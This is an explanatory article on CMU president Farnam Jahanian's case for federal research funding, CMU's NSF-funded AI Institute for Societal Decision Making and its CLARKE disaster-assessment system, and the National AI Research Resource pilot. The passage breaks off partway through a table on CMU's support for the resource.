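# Farnam Jahanian, Carnegie Mellon and US National AI Research Programs

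## Jahanian's case for federal investment in AI research

Farnam Jahanian is a computer scientist and the president of Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), a private research university in Pittsburgh. He spent more than two decades on the engineering faculty of the University of Michigan, where he worked on computer systems and network security. While there, he co-founded the network security company Arbor Networks and later guided it through its sale, according to his biography for *Tech Unheard Episode 9*, a podcast from the chip designer Arm. From 2011 to 2014 he ran the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's university research. He then moved to CMU, where he was vice president for research and provost before becoming its tenth president.

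CMU takes part in three national AI programs. It leads the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making, one of a group of NSF-led university institutes. It has supported the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and students shared access to computing, data, models and training. It also belongs to the AI safety consortium that the National Institute of Standards and Technology convened in 2024. Jahanian was making his public case before CMU took on any of these roles, and his case is much broader. He wants the federal government to spend a lot more on research in general, with AI as one of a handful of priority fields.

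### How federal research money reaches a university

Congress funds research every year, agency by agency. Most of the agencies have a mission, such as health for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or energy for the Department of Energy, and they pay for research that serves it. NSF is the exception, because it funds research across all of science and engineering. Researchers submit proposals, the agency chooses which to fund, and the university administers the grants. On top of the direct costs, the agency pays a percentage for "facilities and administration", meaning the buildings, equipment and office staff that a project uses but doesn't pay for directly. Universities went to court over this overhead rate in 2025.

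At a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 15 April 2021, Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said that a typical NSF grant supports one student at most, so professors are always writing the next proposal. Norm Augustine, a former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, recalled NIH funding 17 percent of the qualified proposals it received (*Reimagining Our Innovation Future*, 2023). The total is still large. In testimony to the same committee, the sociologist Jason Owen-Smith (2026) put federally funded academic research at $64.7 billion in fiscal 2024.

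### The 2021 testimony

Jahanian was the fourth witness at that April 2021 hearing, alongside Arnold, Augustine and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary. The committee was working on a bill to expand NSF. In his written statement, *Reimagining our Innovation Future* (2021), Jahanian described a country at an "inflection point" for three reasons: technology was moving faster, other countries were competing harder, and the gains were going to too few Americans. On the last point, he cited a Brookings Institution finding that five coastal metropolitan areas accounted for 90 percent of the growth in technology jobs.

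Most of his numbers concern the second reason. They cover research and development (R&D), often as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

| Measure | Earlier | Around 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of world R&D spending | 69% (1960) | 29% |
| Federal R&D spending, share of GDP | over 2% (end of the 1960s) | just under 0.7% |
| Federal spending on research alone, share of GDP | about 0.4% for half a century | about 0.4% |
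| All US R&D, public and private, share of GDP | 2.4–2.7% for nearly half a century | 2.4–2.7% |

If federal research held steady near 0.4 percent of GDP while federal R&D fell from 2 percent to 0.7, nearly all of the fall was in development, which turns known principles into working products and costs more than research. Private spending filled the gap, so the national total barely moved. Jahanian attributes the drop in the American share from 69 percent to 29 partly to other countries spending more, which would have lowered the share even during healthy growth at home.

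A couple of the numbers are also less reliable than they appear. At the same hearing, Augustine put federal R&D in the 1960s at 1.5 percent of GDP, while Jahanian said "more than 2", though both gave 0.7 percent as the later figure. Jahanian also compared annual growth of 18 percent in China with 4 percent in the United States, but the Chinese figure covered all R&D investment and the American one covered only federal spending. The evidence still supports a more modest claim that the government's research budget has stayed flat relative to the economy for fifty years, while research has become more important to that economy. This is a good argument for federal investment, but the situation it describes is less alarming than the fall from 69 to 29 suggests.

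His response had four parts, which he called thrusts.

Jahanian first called for federal research funding to double "over the next several years", which on his figures means going from about 0.4 to about 0.8 percent of GDP. He supported both curiosity-driven science and targeted programs in fields like AI and quantum computing, and called choosing between them "a false choice". He placed use-inspired research between the two, meaning research that aims at basic understanding but starts from a practical problem. Moniz gave an example from his former department, the Energy Frontier Research Centers, which do fundamental science on questions raised by energy technology and have produced results used in products.

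Jahanian wanted a new directorate inside NSF to house this kind of work. It would be able to fund large centers, prototypes and early deployment, and to bring researchers together with the people who would use the results. He also wanted Congress to let NSF design the directorate, and warned in the questions afterwards that forcing structures on agencies carried "a significant risk". Moniz, who was more worried, thought NSF could lead on use-inspired research but that a major focus on commercialization would endanger its nature and culture.

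Jahanian got the directorate he wanted, but not the doubling. The House passed the bill he had praised, the NSF for the Future Act, on 28 June 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for a National Secure Data Service, in Context* (2021). NSF set up a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships in March 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that August in the CHIPS and Science Act.

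Jahanian's second set of proposals focused on people. He called for doubling the number of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering, and for offering scholarships in exchange for public service. He also wanted foreign students with advanced degrees to be able to stay in the country, since a third of those who earn American doctorates in science and technology are neither citizens nor permanent residents. He was blunter in the hearing, where he said the government should "stamp a green card" on the diplomas of those in fields of critical need.

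The third thrust was infrastructure, and the fourth was geography. More than 200 institutions each spend at least $50 million a year on R&D, and Jahanian wanted them to anchor regional economies the way CMU had in Pittsburgh after steel declined. NSF now funds something close to this. In July 2026 it chose a consortium of West Virginia University, CMU, the University of Pittsburgh and more than 60 regional partners as one of 12 new Regional Innovation Engines, according to Jahanian's letter to the campus (Carnegie Mellon University, 2026). The consortium will receive up to $160 million over ten years for energy technology.

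### What he asked for in computing and data

Jahanian's infrastructure proposal is the part of his testimony closest to later AI policy. He asked for "targeted investments" in the digital infrastructure behind AI, data analytics, robotics, edge computing (processing data near where a device collects it) and microelectronics. He listed cloud computing for research on a vast scale, sensor networks, testbeds for modeling and simulation, and "living laboratories" where researchers could pilot solutions in practical settings. He counted software, services and operating staff as infrastructure, as well as hardware.

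He also proposed a National Data Initiative to give science, engineering and education a common system for capturing, managing, curating, analyzing, archiving and sharing data at a scale no existing system could handle. Faster broadband would connect the parts of the country that had missed out on research.

Jahanian attached no budget to any of this, named no agency to run it and set no rule for who would get access. He did not mention the NAIRR by name in his written statement, oral statement or answers. His idea overlaps with the NAIRR, since both involve shared computing and data for researchers who could not afford their own, but his testimony is at most support for the general idea. In his five minutes of speaking time, he mentioned infrastructure once, in the list of four thrusts, and then discussed the other three.

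Jerry McNerney, co-chair of the congressional AI caucus, asked how Congress should measure American competitiveness in AI. Jahanian first said that NSF and other agencies had funded 40 to 50 years of foundational research behind AI's apparent overnight success. He suggested measuring the supply of trained people and progress in applying AI to areas like health care and manufacturing, and watching other countries closely. He gave no thresholds, so it's hard to see how the committee could have used these measures.

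### Ethics and risk

Jahanian says little about risk in his case for federal investment. In 2021 he wrote that AI has "ethical, policy and privacy implications", but only in the opening clause of a sentence mainly about the technology's benefits. He also asked that science education and research at all levels address ethics, privacy and effects on the workforce. In the hearing, he called cybersecurity the biggest threat to the country's prosperity and security.

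He returned to ethics in March 2025, when he welcomed guests to a CMU conference on governing generative AI. He said the technology was moving so fast that "our development of ethical and policy frameworks has to keep up". Zico Kolter, who directs CMU's machine learning department, gave a much sharper warning at the same event. He said that systems able to replace a year of a person's work would open up "a mind-boggling array of possibilities in terms of risk", and that there was less time to prepare than people think. Both remarks are in Carnegie Mellon University's *Experts Tackle Generative AI Ethics and Governance at 2025 K&L Gates–CMU Conference* (2025).

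On an Arm podcast released in September 2025, Jahanian said he doubts that AI will mimic human intelligence. He argued that nobody can claim to have replicated intelligence or creativity, because nobody has a model of them. He expects AI to augment people instead, taking over routine work in research as machines did in factories. He also expects some jobs to disappear, many to change, and new ones to appear. Yet he said that AI can come up with ideas that people perhaps could not, and that this was "already happening". The two positions are compatible, but the second matters more for questions of risk, because a system can do a person's work, or cause damage, without thinking like a person. The only hazard he discussed at length was energy use. He cited data suggesting that data centers' share of American electricity would rise from 2 percent to about 12 percent within a few years, and called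 for research on their environmental impact.

A search found no statement by Jahanian on AI regulation or catastrophic risk, and nothing on AI safety more specific than the remarks above. The search covered the testimony, the podcast, his 2026 interview with *Scientific American* and Carnegie Mellon's lists of his press coverage from 2024 to 2026. He may well have spoken about these subjects elsewhere.

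### From doubling the budget to defending it

By 2025, federal research funding itself was in doubt. In February, the NIH moved to cut what it pays universities for overhead, and CMU joined a lawsuit by the Association of American Universities to stop the cut. Explaining the suit to the campus, Jahanian wrote that the change would "drastically undercut" what research universities do. In May, CMU joined a second suit, against NSF, over a 15 percent cap on overhead for all future grants, as he reported in a message in the archive of Carnegie Mellon University.

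Between the two suits, Jahanian wrote a long letter to the university about federal funding. WVIA's *CMU president pens letter addressing federal funding turmoil, China ties* (2025) quotes him calling the potential harm to the country's research enterprise "real". In April he signed a letter in which nearly 200 college presidents condemned "unprecedented government overreach and political interference". He was the only signatory from southwestern Pennsylvania.

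Then in July CMU hosted the Pennsylvania Energy and Innovation Summit, which Senator David McCormick convened and President Trump attended. The university was also suing the administration that year. Some on campus objected to the summit. In a letter that Carnegie Mellon University published the day before the event, Jahanian replied that CMU had defended its position when it disagreed with the administration, for example over research cuts and support for international students, but that a university should bring people together even when it disagrees with them. The same day, he published an opinion piece in the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* under a headline calling the summit very good for western Pennsylvania. He opened it by asking how the United States could keep its edge in AI, energy and advanced technology. At the summit, he returned to his second thrust from 2021, saying "we cannot win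 the AI race without winning the race for talent", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Energy and Innovation Summit Brings Government and Industry Leadership to CMU*.

Carnegie Mellon spends about $727 million on research, of which about $456 million (63 percent) is federal money, according to the university's *Jahanian Says This Moment is Tailor-Made for CMU* (2026), a report on his State of the University address. In the address, Jahanian listed pressure on federal research funding among the "structural headwinds" facing universities, but argued that CMU's strengths in robotics, cybersecurity and AI for science matched national priorities. Higher Ed Dive reported that CMU laid off 75 people at its Software Engineering Institute, a tenth of the staff there, and that the vice president for research attributed this partly to shifting federal priorities.

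None of this has changed Jahanian's argument much. In *Farnam Jahanian*, a June 2026 interview for *Scientific American* (Nuwer, 2026), he praised "smart, strategic, early and sustained investment by the federal government" in a sentence he had used word for word in 2021. His three examples of where to place large bets were still AI, advanced manufacturing and quantum computing. But he asked for less than before. Instead of a doubling, he wanted the country to "renew and modernize" the partnership between universities and government at a time of "serious cuts", and he added that universities had to win back public trust.

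In September 2026 the financier Kenneth Griffin gave CMU $3 billion, more than six times what it spends in federal research money in a year. The gift does little to weaken the general case for public funding, because two thirds of it will go to a new campus in Miami and very few universities can expect a donor like that.

### Does the self-driving car prove the point?

Jahanian's main evidence in 2021 was the self-driving car, whose history he starts in 1980. From then until 2003, university centers funded by eight federal agencies worked on obstacle detection, computer vision, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and the other parts a driverless car needs. These centers relied on computer science departments that NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had helped to build since the 1960s. Many people start the story later, on 13 March 2004, when 15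 vehicles competed to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in a race that DARPA organized to speed up work on driverless vehicles. By 2021 Pittsburgh had more than 80 robotics companies, many of them direct offshoots of CMU, with over 3,000 employees.

Jahanian's colleagues also link commercial success to earlier research. Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Deploys the Future of AI* (2025) describes a Pittsburgh conference in September 2025 at which Kolter traced the car company Waymo to a team from a later DARPA race. The computer science dean, Martial Hebert, said there that billion-dollar start-ups grow out of "very long-term research".

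This history is convincing. Public money supported the research for decades before there was much of an industry. But Jahanian picked this case because it worked. He doesn't say how many research programs from the same period failed, and Arnold reminded the committee that many programs do. He also doesn't say what the research cost, so nobody can calculate a return from his testimony. The largest benefit he cites, $2 trillion for the American economy by 2050, is a forecast from a 2017 report that a consultancy prepared for Intel. None of this shows what additional funding would achieve today, which is the question Congress has to decide.

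At the hearing, Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, asked why the government should pay laboratories to work on problems that private firms had already solved. Arnold and Augustine mostly agreed that it shouldn't, but Augustine gave a good reason for public funding of basic research. His company once sent its president to Wall Street to announce an increase in research spending, and the share price fell 11 percent in four days. Investors who hold a stock for months won't pay for results that take a decade. This argument applies less well to AI, because technology companies pay for much AI research themselves. The case for public money in AI is therefore strongest for work that no firm can profit from and for training the people firms go on to hire.

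The strongest objection to Jahanian's proposal is about timing, and it came from people who wanted more research funding. Jake LaTurner, a Kansas Republican, feared a "one-time money dump" that Congress could not sustain. Augustine shared that concern and counted the earlier doubling of the NIH budget among the "shot in the arm" episodes that the country should stop repeating. He said that when a surge ends, the jobs disappear, and young people notice and choose another field. Jahanian's plan to double the number of graduate students and postdocs would help spend a bigger budget well, but it would also leave twice as many people vulnerable to cuts if the budget later fell.

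Jahanian replied that research has long and unpredictable incubation periods, so the investment has to be sustained. That's right, as the self-driving car shows, but it supports a steady commitment over 25 years rather than a doubling within several years, unless later Congresses keep funding the increase. Don Beyer, the Virginia Democrat who closed the hearing, pointed out that one Congress can't commit the next, and that the only way around this was mandatory spending, which doesn't depend on the yearly vote. He had been working for several years on a much weaker measure, a resolution stating the House's opinion that research funding should grow by 4 percent a year.

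## The AI Institute for Societal Decision Making

The National AI Research Institutes program funds groups of universities for about five years at a time. That protects them from some of the yearly budget fights in Congress, but five years is much shorter than the decades of support behind the self-driving car. The program is also close to the use-inspired research Jahanian asked for, since most institutes pair basic work on AI with a practical problem. CMU leads one of them, the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making (AI-SDM), which works on disasters and public health.

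### How the institutes program works

NSF sets research themes for each round, and groups of universities submit competing proposals. Each winning group has one lead university and gets about $20 million over five years. Seven institutes started in 2020, and NSF added eleven in 2021, on themes that ranged from farming to computer networks. In May 2023, NSF announced seven more for $140 million, which brought the program's total to nearly half a billion dollars.

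Other agencies and companies help NSF pay for some of the institutes. The Department of Agriculture paid for both farming institutes in the 2021 round, while Amazon, Google, Intel and Accenture each helped pay for at least one other. The partners in 2023 included the Departments of Defense, Education and Homeland Security, as well as NIST and IBM. AI-SDM has no such partner, so NSF provides all of its $20 million.

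CMU researchers had already joined four institutes from the 2021 round. AI-CARING, led by Georgia Tech, develops AI that learns how older adults and their caregivers behave over months and years and helps them coordinate care. AI-EDGE, led by Ohio State, uses AI to design wireless networks that repair and tune themselves. AIIRA, led by Iowa State, builds detailed computer models of plants to help farming cope with climate change. AgAID, led by Washington State, makes prediction tools and robots for farms that are short of labor or water.

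AI-SDM was the fifth institute with CMU researchers and the first that CMU led. The program has since continued under a new administration. In 2025 NSF put $100 million into five institutes and a central hub, and presented the round as part of the White House's AI Action Plan. CMU leads none of these. NSF's announcement names only the lead universities, so it doesn't show whether CMU researchers are partners in any of the institutes or the hub.

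### The institute's design

Aarti Singh, a professor of machine learning at CMU, directs AI-SDM. Her co-director is Cleotilde Gonzalez, who studies how people make decisions in CMU's Department of Social and Decision Sciences. The other founding members were Harvard, Boston Children's Hospital, Howard, Penn State, Texas A&M, the University of Washington, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation, Navajo Technical University and Winchester Thurston, a Pittsburgh school. The grant averages $4 million a year for all ten organizations.

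In the launch announcement, Aupperlee and Kish's *CMU Leads NSF AI Institute for Societal Decision Making* (2023), the vice president for research, Theresa Mayer, speaks for the university, and Singh and six other CMU professors describe the research. The announcement does not quote Jahanian.

AI-SDM divides its basic research into four areas. Gonzalez and Christopher Dancy of Penn State model how people make decisions. A second group develops AI that can plan when conditions keep changing and goals conflict. Ariel Procaccia of Harvard and Aaditya Ramdas of CMU look for ways to combine the judgments of several people and machines into one decision. Two CMU philosophers, Kun Zhang and Peter Spirtes, work on causal and counterfactual reasoning, which would let an emergency manager ask whether sending supplies to a different town would have turned out better. Separate teams apply the results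 to public health and disaster management, and a MITRE researcher studies why agencies do or don't adopt such tools.

In all this work, the institute aims for human-AI complementarity, meaning that a person and an AI system together make better decisions than either would alone. To achieve this, the institute needs a good account of how people decide on their own.

### A model of human choice

Gonzalez and two colleagues published instance-based learning theory in 2003, twenty years before the institute existed. In their theory, people choose by remembering what happened in similar situations. A model of this kind stores each experience as an "instance" made up of the situation, the choice and how well it turned out (its utility). It doesn't need a large training set, according to *SpeedyIBL* (2021), a paper on software for such models.

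Seow, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the prediction of individual engagement in recommendations using cognitive models*, a paper that credits AI-SDM's grant, give the calculation in three steps. The model first works out the activation of each instance, meaning how easily it comes to mind:

$$A_i = \ln\Big(\sum_j (t - t_{i,j})^{-d}\Big) + \mu \sum_k w_k\,(\mathrm{Sim}_k - 1) + \sigma\xi$$

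Here $t$ is the present, $t_{i,j}$ are the times when instance $i$ happened, and $d$ is the rate of forgetting, so the logarithm is larger for experiences that are recent or frequent. $\mathrm{Sim}_k$ is 1 when the old situation matches the new one on feature $k$ and less when it doesn't, so the middle term is a penalty for mismatch. The weight $w_k$ is how much this person cares about the feature, and $\mu$ scales the penalty. The last term is random noise.

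The model then turns activations into retrieval probabilities, and uses those to average the utilities of past instances of the same choice. The average is called the blended value:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}}, \qquad V(a) = \sum_i P_i u_i$$

A low temperature $\tau$ lets the most active memory dominate. The simulated person takes the option with the highest blended value.

Suppose a coastal resident hears that a strong hurricane is coming. She remembers staying home three times. This example uses invented values of $d = 0.5$, $\mu = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, with no noise and a weight of 2 on the strength of the storm.

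| Memory of staying | Years ago | Similarity | Utility | Activation | Retrieval probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak storm, no damage | 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Strong storm, house flooded | 16 | 1 | −100 | −1.39 | 0.33 |

The blended value of staying is 0.67 × 0 + 0.33 × (−100), or about −33. Each past evacuation cost her 20 in money and trouble, so leaving is worth −20, and she leaves. If she ignored the strength of the storm ($w = 0$), the two quiet storms would outweigh the flood, staying would be worth −13, and she would stay. If the flood had also been only four years ago, staying would be worth −23, and she would leave. The theory can explain why a few harmless storms make people complacent without assuming that they are stupid or reckless. But the result depends heavily on the weights, which researchers have to estimate from each person's behavior.

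Seow and colleagues did this for 210 mothers in India. The nonprofit ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, but many stop listening, and its staff can phone only a few of them each week. The researchers built a separate model for each mother from 25 weeks of data and used it to predict how much she would listen in each of the next 14 weeks. The average error was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) trained on all the mothers together.

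The cognitive models' better forecasts did not lead to better choices. In a simulation where staff could call six mothers a week, the LSTM's picks kept 61 percent of the women engaged on average. The cognitive models' picks kept just under 56 percent engaged, about the same as calling everyone in turn. With no calls, 46 percent stayed engaged. Seow and colleagues point out that another LSTM generated the mothers' simulated responses, which may have favored the LSTM. A simpler possible reason is that none of the mothers got a call during the weeks used to measure accuracy, so that test couldn't show which model best predicts the effect of a call, which is what staff need to know.

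### CLARKE after two hurricanes

CLARKE, the institute's best-known system, comes from Texas A&M. After a major disaster, drone crews can bring back hundreds of gigabytes of images a day, more than experts can review. CLARKE adds building outlines from a public database to a map stitched together from these images, then labels the damage to each building. It can also label roads.

Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, had 130 people label 21,716 buildings in drone images from ten disasters. They trained eight models on six of the disasters and tested them on the other four, which is a fair test of how a model will do in a new disaster. The best model had a macro F1 of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing, so it had learned a lot but was still far from reliable. F1 combines the share of a model's labels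 that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and macro F1 weights all five damage classes equally, however rare they are.

Florida used CLARKE after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. The system assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing, and the researchers checked its output by hand. *Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that in all cases the images took about a day to reach the researchers, mostly because of poor connections in the field.

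That paper describes what went wrong. To send out images of Dekle Beach after Helene, the crew shrank them to a much lower resolution than the model had trained on. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution images, 82.6 percent of the labels changed. Aligning the building outlines with the images changed 39.1 percent. The 415 buildings seem to include those at Dekle Beach, since the reported size of the Helene data equals the combined size of the files from both of that storm's missions. If so, emergency managers received usable labels for fewer than 415 buildings.

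The newest test was an exercise on 19 May 2026, in which teams in Florida and Missouri flew drones over areas where there had been no disaster. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a micro F1 of 0.834 for buildings and calls that part of the system mature. This is too generous, because only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. Micro F1 here is the share of buildings labeled correctly, so a program that called every building undamaged could have scored about 0.9. The result shows that CLARKE mostly avoids false alarms on intact buildings, including in Missouri, but provides very little evidence of how well it finds damage.

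CLARKE marked 35 percent of the road length as damaged when about 5 percent was. The errors often came from road lines that didn't match the images, or from shadows and dark asphalt. The researchers concluded that the road component isn't ready for use. Computing took 3.5 minutes on average, but uploading took around an hour, even with the phone networks intact. Running the model next to the drone crew would remove most of that delay, but someone who understands machine learning still has to check the output, and few crews include such a person.

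### From labels to decisions

These numbers don't show whether anyone made a better decision. Manzini, Perali and Murphy acknowledge that nobody has yet meaningfully measured CLARKE's impact. They trained 91 disaster workers, who asked only one question about how well the model performed. The trainees cared more about whether the output would fit their existing maps and spreadsheets. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and eleven said "maybe".

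*A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) offers the best clue about how responders behave in the field. It reports that in the same two hurricanes, responders immediately inspected the roads that the model flagged as damaged and largely ignored its "clear" labels. An occasional false alarm would therefore waste little time, but at the rate seen in the 2026 exercise, responders would spend much of their time inspecting undamaged roads.

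*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how to measure decisions properly. It describes SAHELI, a system that picks which of ARMMAN's mothers in India to phone. The system estimates how likely each woman is to start or stop listening, with and without a call, and ranks the women by how much a call now would help in the long run. The project began in 2020 and doesn't credit AI-SDM, so it isn't an achievement of the institute. But Milind Tambe of Harvard, who worked on it, also co-wrote the paper by Seow and colleagues.

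One of SAHELI's trials randomly assigned 9,000 mothers to three equal groups. The first got no calls. In the other two, staff made 300 calls a week for six weeks, guided by different versions of the model. The version trained to predict the mothers' behavior accurately prevented 10 percent of the drop in listening, while the version trained directly on the quality of the final choice prevented 31 percent. Both had the same budget for calls, so the difference came from what the researchers trained the model to do. This is strong evidence that accuracy on test data is a poor substitute for measuring the quality of decisions.

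A later trial tested whether the calls changed women's health habits. In a survey of 1,554 women, those whom staff had called scored 0.31 on still taking calcium after delivery, compared with 0.24 for similar women in the control group. The gain for iron pills was slightly smaller and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.098). These effects are modest and self-reported, but they are effects on people's lives, which CLARKE's evaluations don't yet include.

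### When advice from AI helps

In SAHELI, the software picks the mothers and a health worker talks to them. Complementarity is harder to achieve when a person and an AI system both judge the same question and the person must decide how much to trust the system. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026), both at CMU, worked out when this arrangement is sure to help. AI-SDM's grant supported the work.

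They assume that a forecaster knows how good her own forecasts are and can see how they compare with the AI's, but doesn't know exactly how well the AI tracks the truth. An emergency manager with a new tool and an unfamiliar kind of storm is in roughly this position. If the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors don't tend to go the same way as hers, there is a rule for combining the two forecasts that is guaranteed to reduce her average squared error. If they do tend to make the same mistakes, the guarantee holds only when

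$$\gamma < \delta \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

where $\gamma$ is the most their errors could vary together, $\delta$ is the least the AI's forecast could vary with the truth $\theta$, and the fraction is the share of the variation in her own forecasts $\phi_H$ that is just noise. For a very good forecaster, that fraction is close to zero, so even a small overlap in errors removes the guarantee. She might still benefit from the AI, but she can't be sure of it in advance. If she knew exactly how accurate the AI was, any new information in its forecast would be useful to her.

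Byun and Wilder then checked whether real errors overlap. They compared OpenAI's GPT-5 and a smaller version of it with human forecasters on a benchmark of future events and on 43 social science experiments. At baseline, the errors correlated at 0.96 on the events and 0.22 on the experiments. The researchers tried to lower the correlation with prompts, such as telling the model to be contrarian, but only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made it negative. In that case, the combined forecast had about 6 percent less error than the statistically corrected human forecasts. On the event questions, the gain from combining forecasts was close to zero with every prompt.

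GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may make different mistakes. The study also combined existing forecasts by formula, so it doesn't show how people would respond to the advice. Still, it's a useful warning for an institute founded on complementarity, because a more accurate AI won't necessarily help an expert much if it makes the same mistakes. Byun and Wilder suggest training models to supply what people miss, which would be a good use of the institute's remaining time.

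### Funding and renewal

The five-year award ends in 2028. NSF has not announced a renewal, but in 2025 it made new awards to three of the seven institutes from 2020. There is no public sign that the 2025 and 2026 cuts affected AI-SDM's grant. The 15 percent overhead cap that CMU challenged in court applied to future NSF grants, so it threatened a renewal more than the current award. Because no other agency shares the cost, AI-SDM would be more exposed to an NSF cut than most of the institutes announced with it.

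Carnegie Mellon University's *National/Local News*, a list of the institute's press coverage, includes coverage of a partnership with Meta on emergency response tools in June 2026 and more work with Florida's emergency managers in November. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues expected Florida to use CLARKE's building assessments during the 2026 hurricane season. They plan to work on the road component and on having the system flag images it is likely to assess incorrectly.

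## The National AI Research Resource and CMU's support for it

AI-SDM's grant pays for a lot of research on human decisions, but it would cover little of the cost of training a large AI model, and most university groups have much less money. The federal government is trying to help these groups through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which pools resources from public agencies and private companies.

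### What universities lack

To find out why an AI model behaves badly, a researcher often has to retrain it several times, changing one thing each time. Each run can tie up expensive processors for days or weeks, and the researcher also needs the training data. The NAIRR Task Force wrote in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) that these resources are "often unavailable to researchers beyond those at well-resourced technology companies and universities".

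CMU has more computing resources than many universities, since it shares a supercomputing center with the University of Pittsburgh. A small college would probably gain more from the NAIRR than CMU would. But CMU also has a financial interest in supporting it, because its center could compete for federal money as a supplier.

The task force thought the divide harmed the field as well as the people who lacked access. If only a few organizations can do the research, fewer kinds of people choose the questions, and some ideas never get tried. The task force expected wider access to help work on auditing, testing and AI safety in particular.

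### From a research cloud to a plan

In 2020 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence called for a National Research Cloud, a government-supported source of computing power and data for academic researchers. Twenty-two university presidents and provosts backed the idea in a letter. The National Security Commission on AI also recommended a shared resource. Senator Martin Heinrich's office, in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*, says Stanford "significantly advanced the concept".

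Congress was more cautious. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, it directed NSF and the White House science office to form a task force that would first decide whether the idea was feasible and draw up a roadmap. The task force's 12 experts came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organizations. They included Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford institute, and Andrew Moore, a Google Cloud vice president and former CMU dean of computer science. They began work in June 2021 and delivered their final report in January 2023.

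The task force proposed a federation of many providers, which would offer their machines, data and software through a single website, rather than one giant government computer. One federal agency would house the program, and a steering committee from several agencies would set its direction. An independent organization would run it from day to day without owning all the hardware. Federal agencies would choose the providers through funding competitions.

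Users would have to be in the United States or affiliated with an American organization. The task force wanted to admit universities, nonprofits, startups and small businesses. It also recommended two separate zones. NAIRR-Open would follow the fairly relaxed practices of open science, while NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as medical records, under stricter controls.

The budget was $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Most of it, $2.25 billion, would pay for the resources themselves, in three rounds of $750 million. Each round of equipment would last six years, and a new round every two years would keep the NAIRR up to date. Running the organization would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation $5 million.

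This was meant to buy what the task force called capacity, the ability to serve many users, and capability, the ability to train models that need a great deal of computing. A program that divides its machines into many small grants can have plenty of capacity but very little capability.

### How the pilot works

The task force's plan called for Congress to first pass a law and provide money for the National AI Research Resource. It also suggested a pilot that could run alongside the main project and get resources to researchers sooner. Congress never took that first step, so the pilot, which NSF launched in January 2024, became the whole program.

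Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring the pilot, but an NSF spokesman said in 2025 that the pilot was still running, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. The Trump administration then adopted the idea in its AI Action Plan. The goals changed slightly, as the task force had wanted to "increase diversity of talent" and NSF now wants to expand the AI workforce instead.

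Users start at the pilot's website. Anyone can use the open datasets and open models there, according to NSF's brochure for researchers, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Users have to apply for computing time and for access to some companies' models. Successful applicants get time on a machine, cloud credits or access to a model, but not cash, so they still need a grant from elsewhere to pay their students. Teachers can also apply for resources for their classes.

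Thirteen federal agencies besides NSF contribute. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer and works with the National Institutes of Health on the secure zone. NASA and the Department of Agriculture supply data. Among the companies, Amazon promised credits for at least 20 projects, and Cerebras offered time on its AI computers.

Some of the grants are large by academic standards. Nvidia gives researchers at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). A DGX machine normally holds eight processors, so the smallest grant comes to about 23,000 processor-hours. The nonprofit EleutherAI offered the pilot 100,000 hours to help researchers train a single large model for science. The smallest Nvidia grant is therefore enough to adapt an existing model or train a modest one, but not to build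 one close to those the leading companies sell.

### Pittsburgh's part

CMU and the University of Pittsburgh jointly run the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Its contributions to the pilot include time on Neocortex, an NSF-funded computer built around Cerebras processors. Each processor is a single chip about the size of a dinner plate. Most AI computers spread work over many smaller chips and lose time moving data between them. A chip this large partly avoids that delay. Neocortex let researchers try a design that few universities could buy.

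The best-documented award with a CMU connection went to AIIRA, the farming institute that CMU researchers joined in 2021. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes how the institute used NAIRR computing to train a model that identifies insects, weeds and plant diseases. The training dataset, ARBORETUM, has more than 134 million images, each paired with a text description. A model that learns from both can connect a pest's appearance with written information about it, which NSF says makes its identifications more accurate and useful than those of image-only tools.

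This is a good example of what the NAIRR is for. Farm pests are an important problem, the dataset is far too big for an ordinary university laboratory to train on, and the work didn't depend on a company expecting to profit from it. But Iowa State leads the institute, and NSF names no CMU researcher in its account. NSF also gives no accuracy figures and doesn't say whether farmers use the model yet.

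### Who at CMU supported what

CMU's own record on the NAIRR is longer than its president's.

| Date | Event | CMU or Jahanian |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Letter from 22 university presidents and provosts for a National Research Cloud | No evidence found that Jahanian signed |
| June 2020 | Bill to create the task force | CMU endorsed it |
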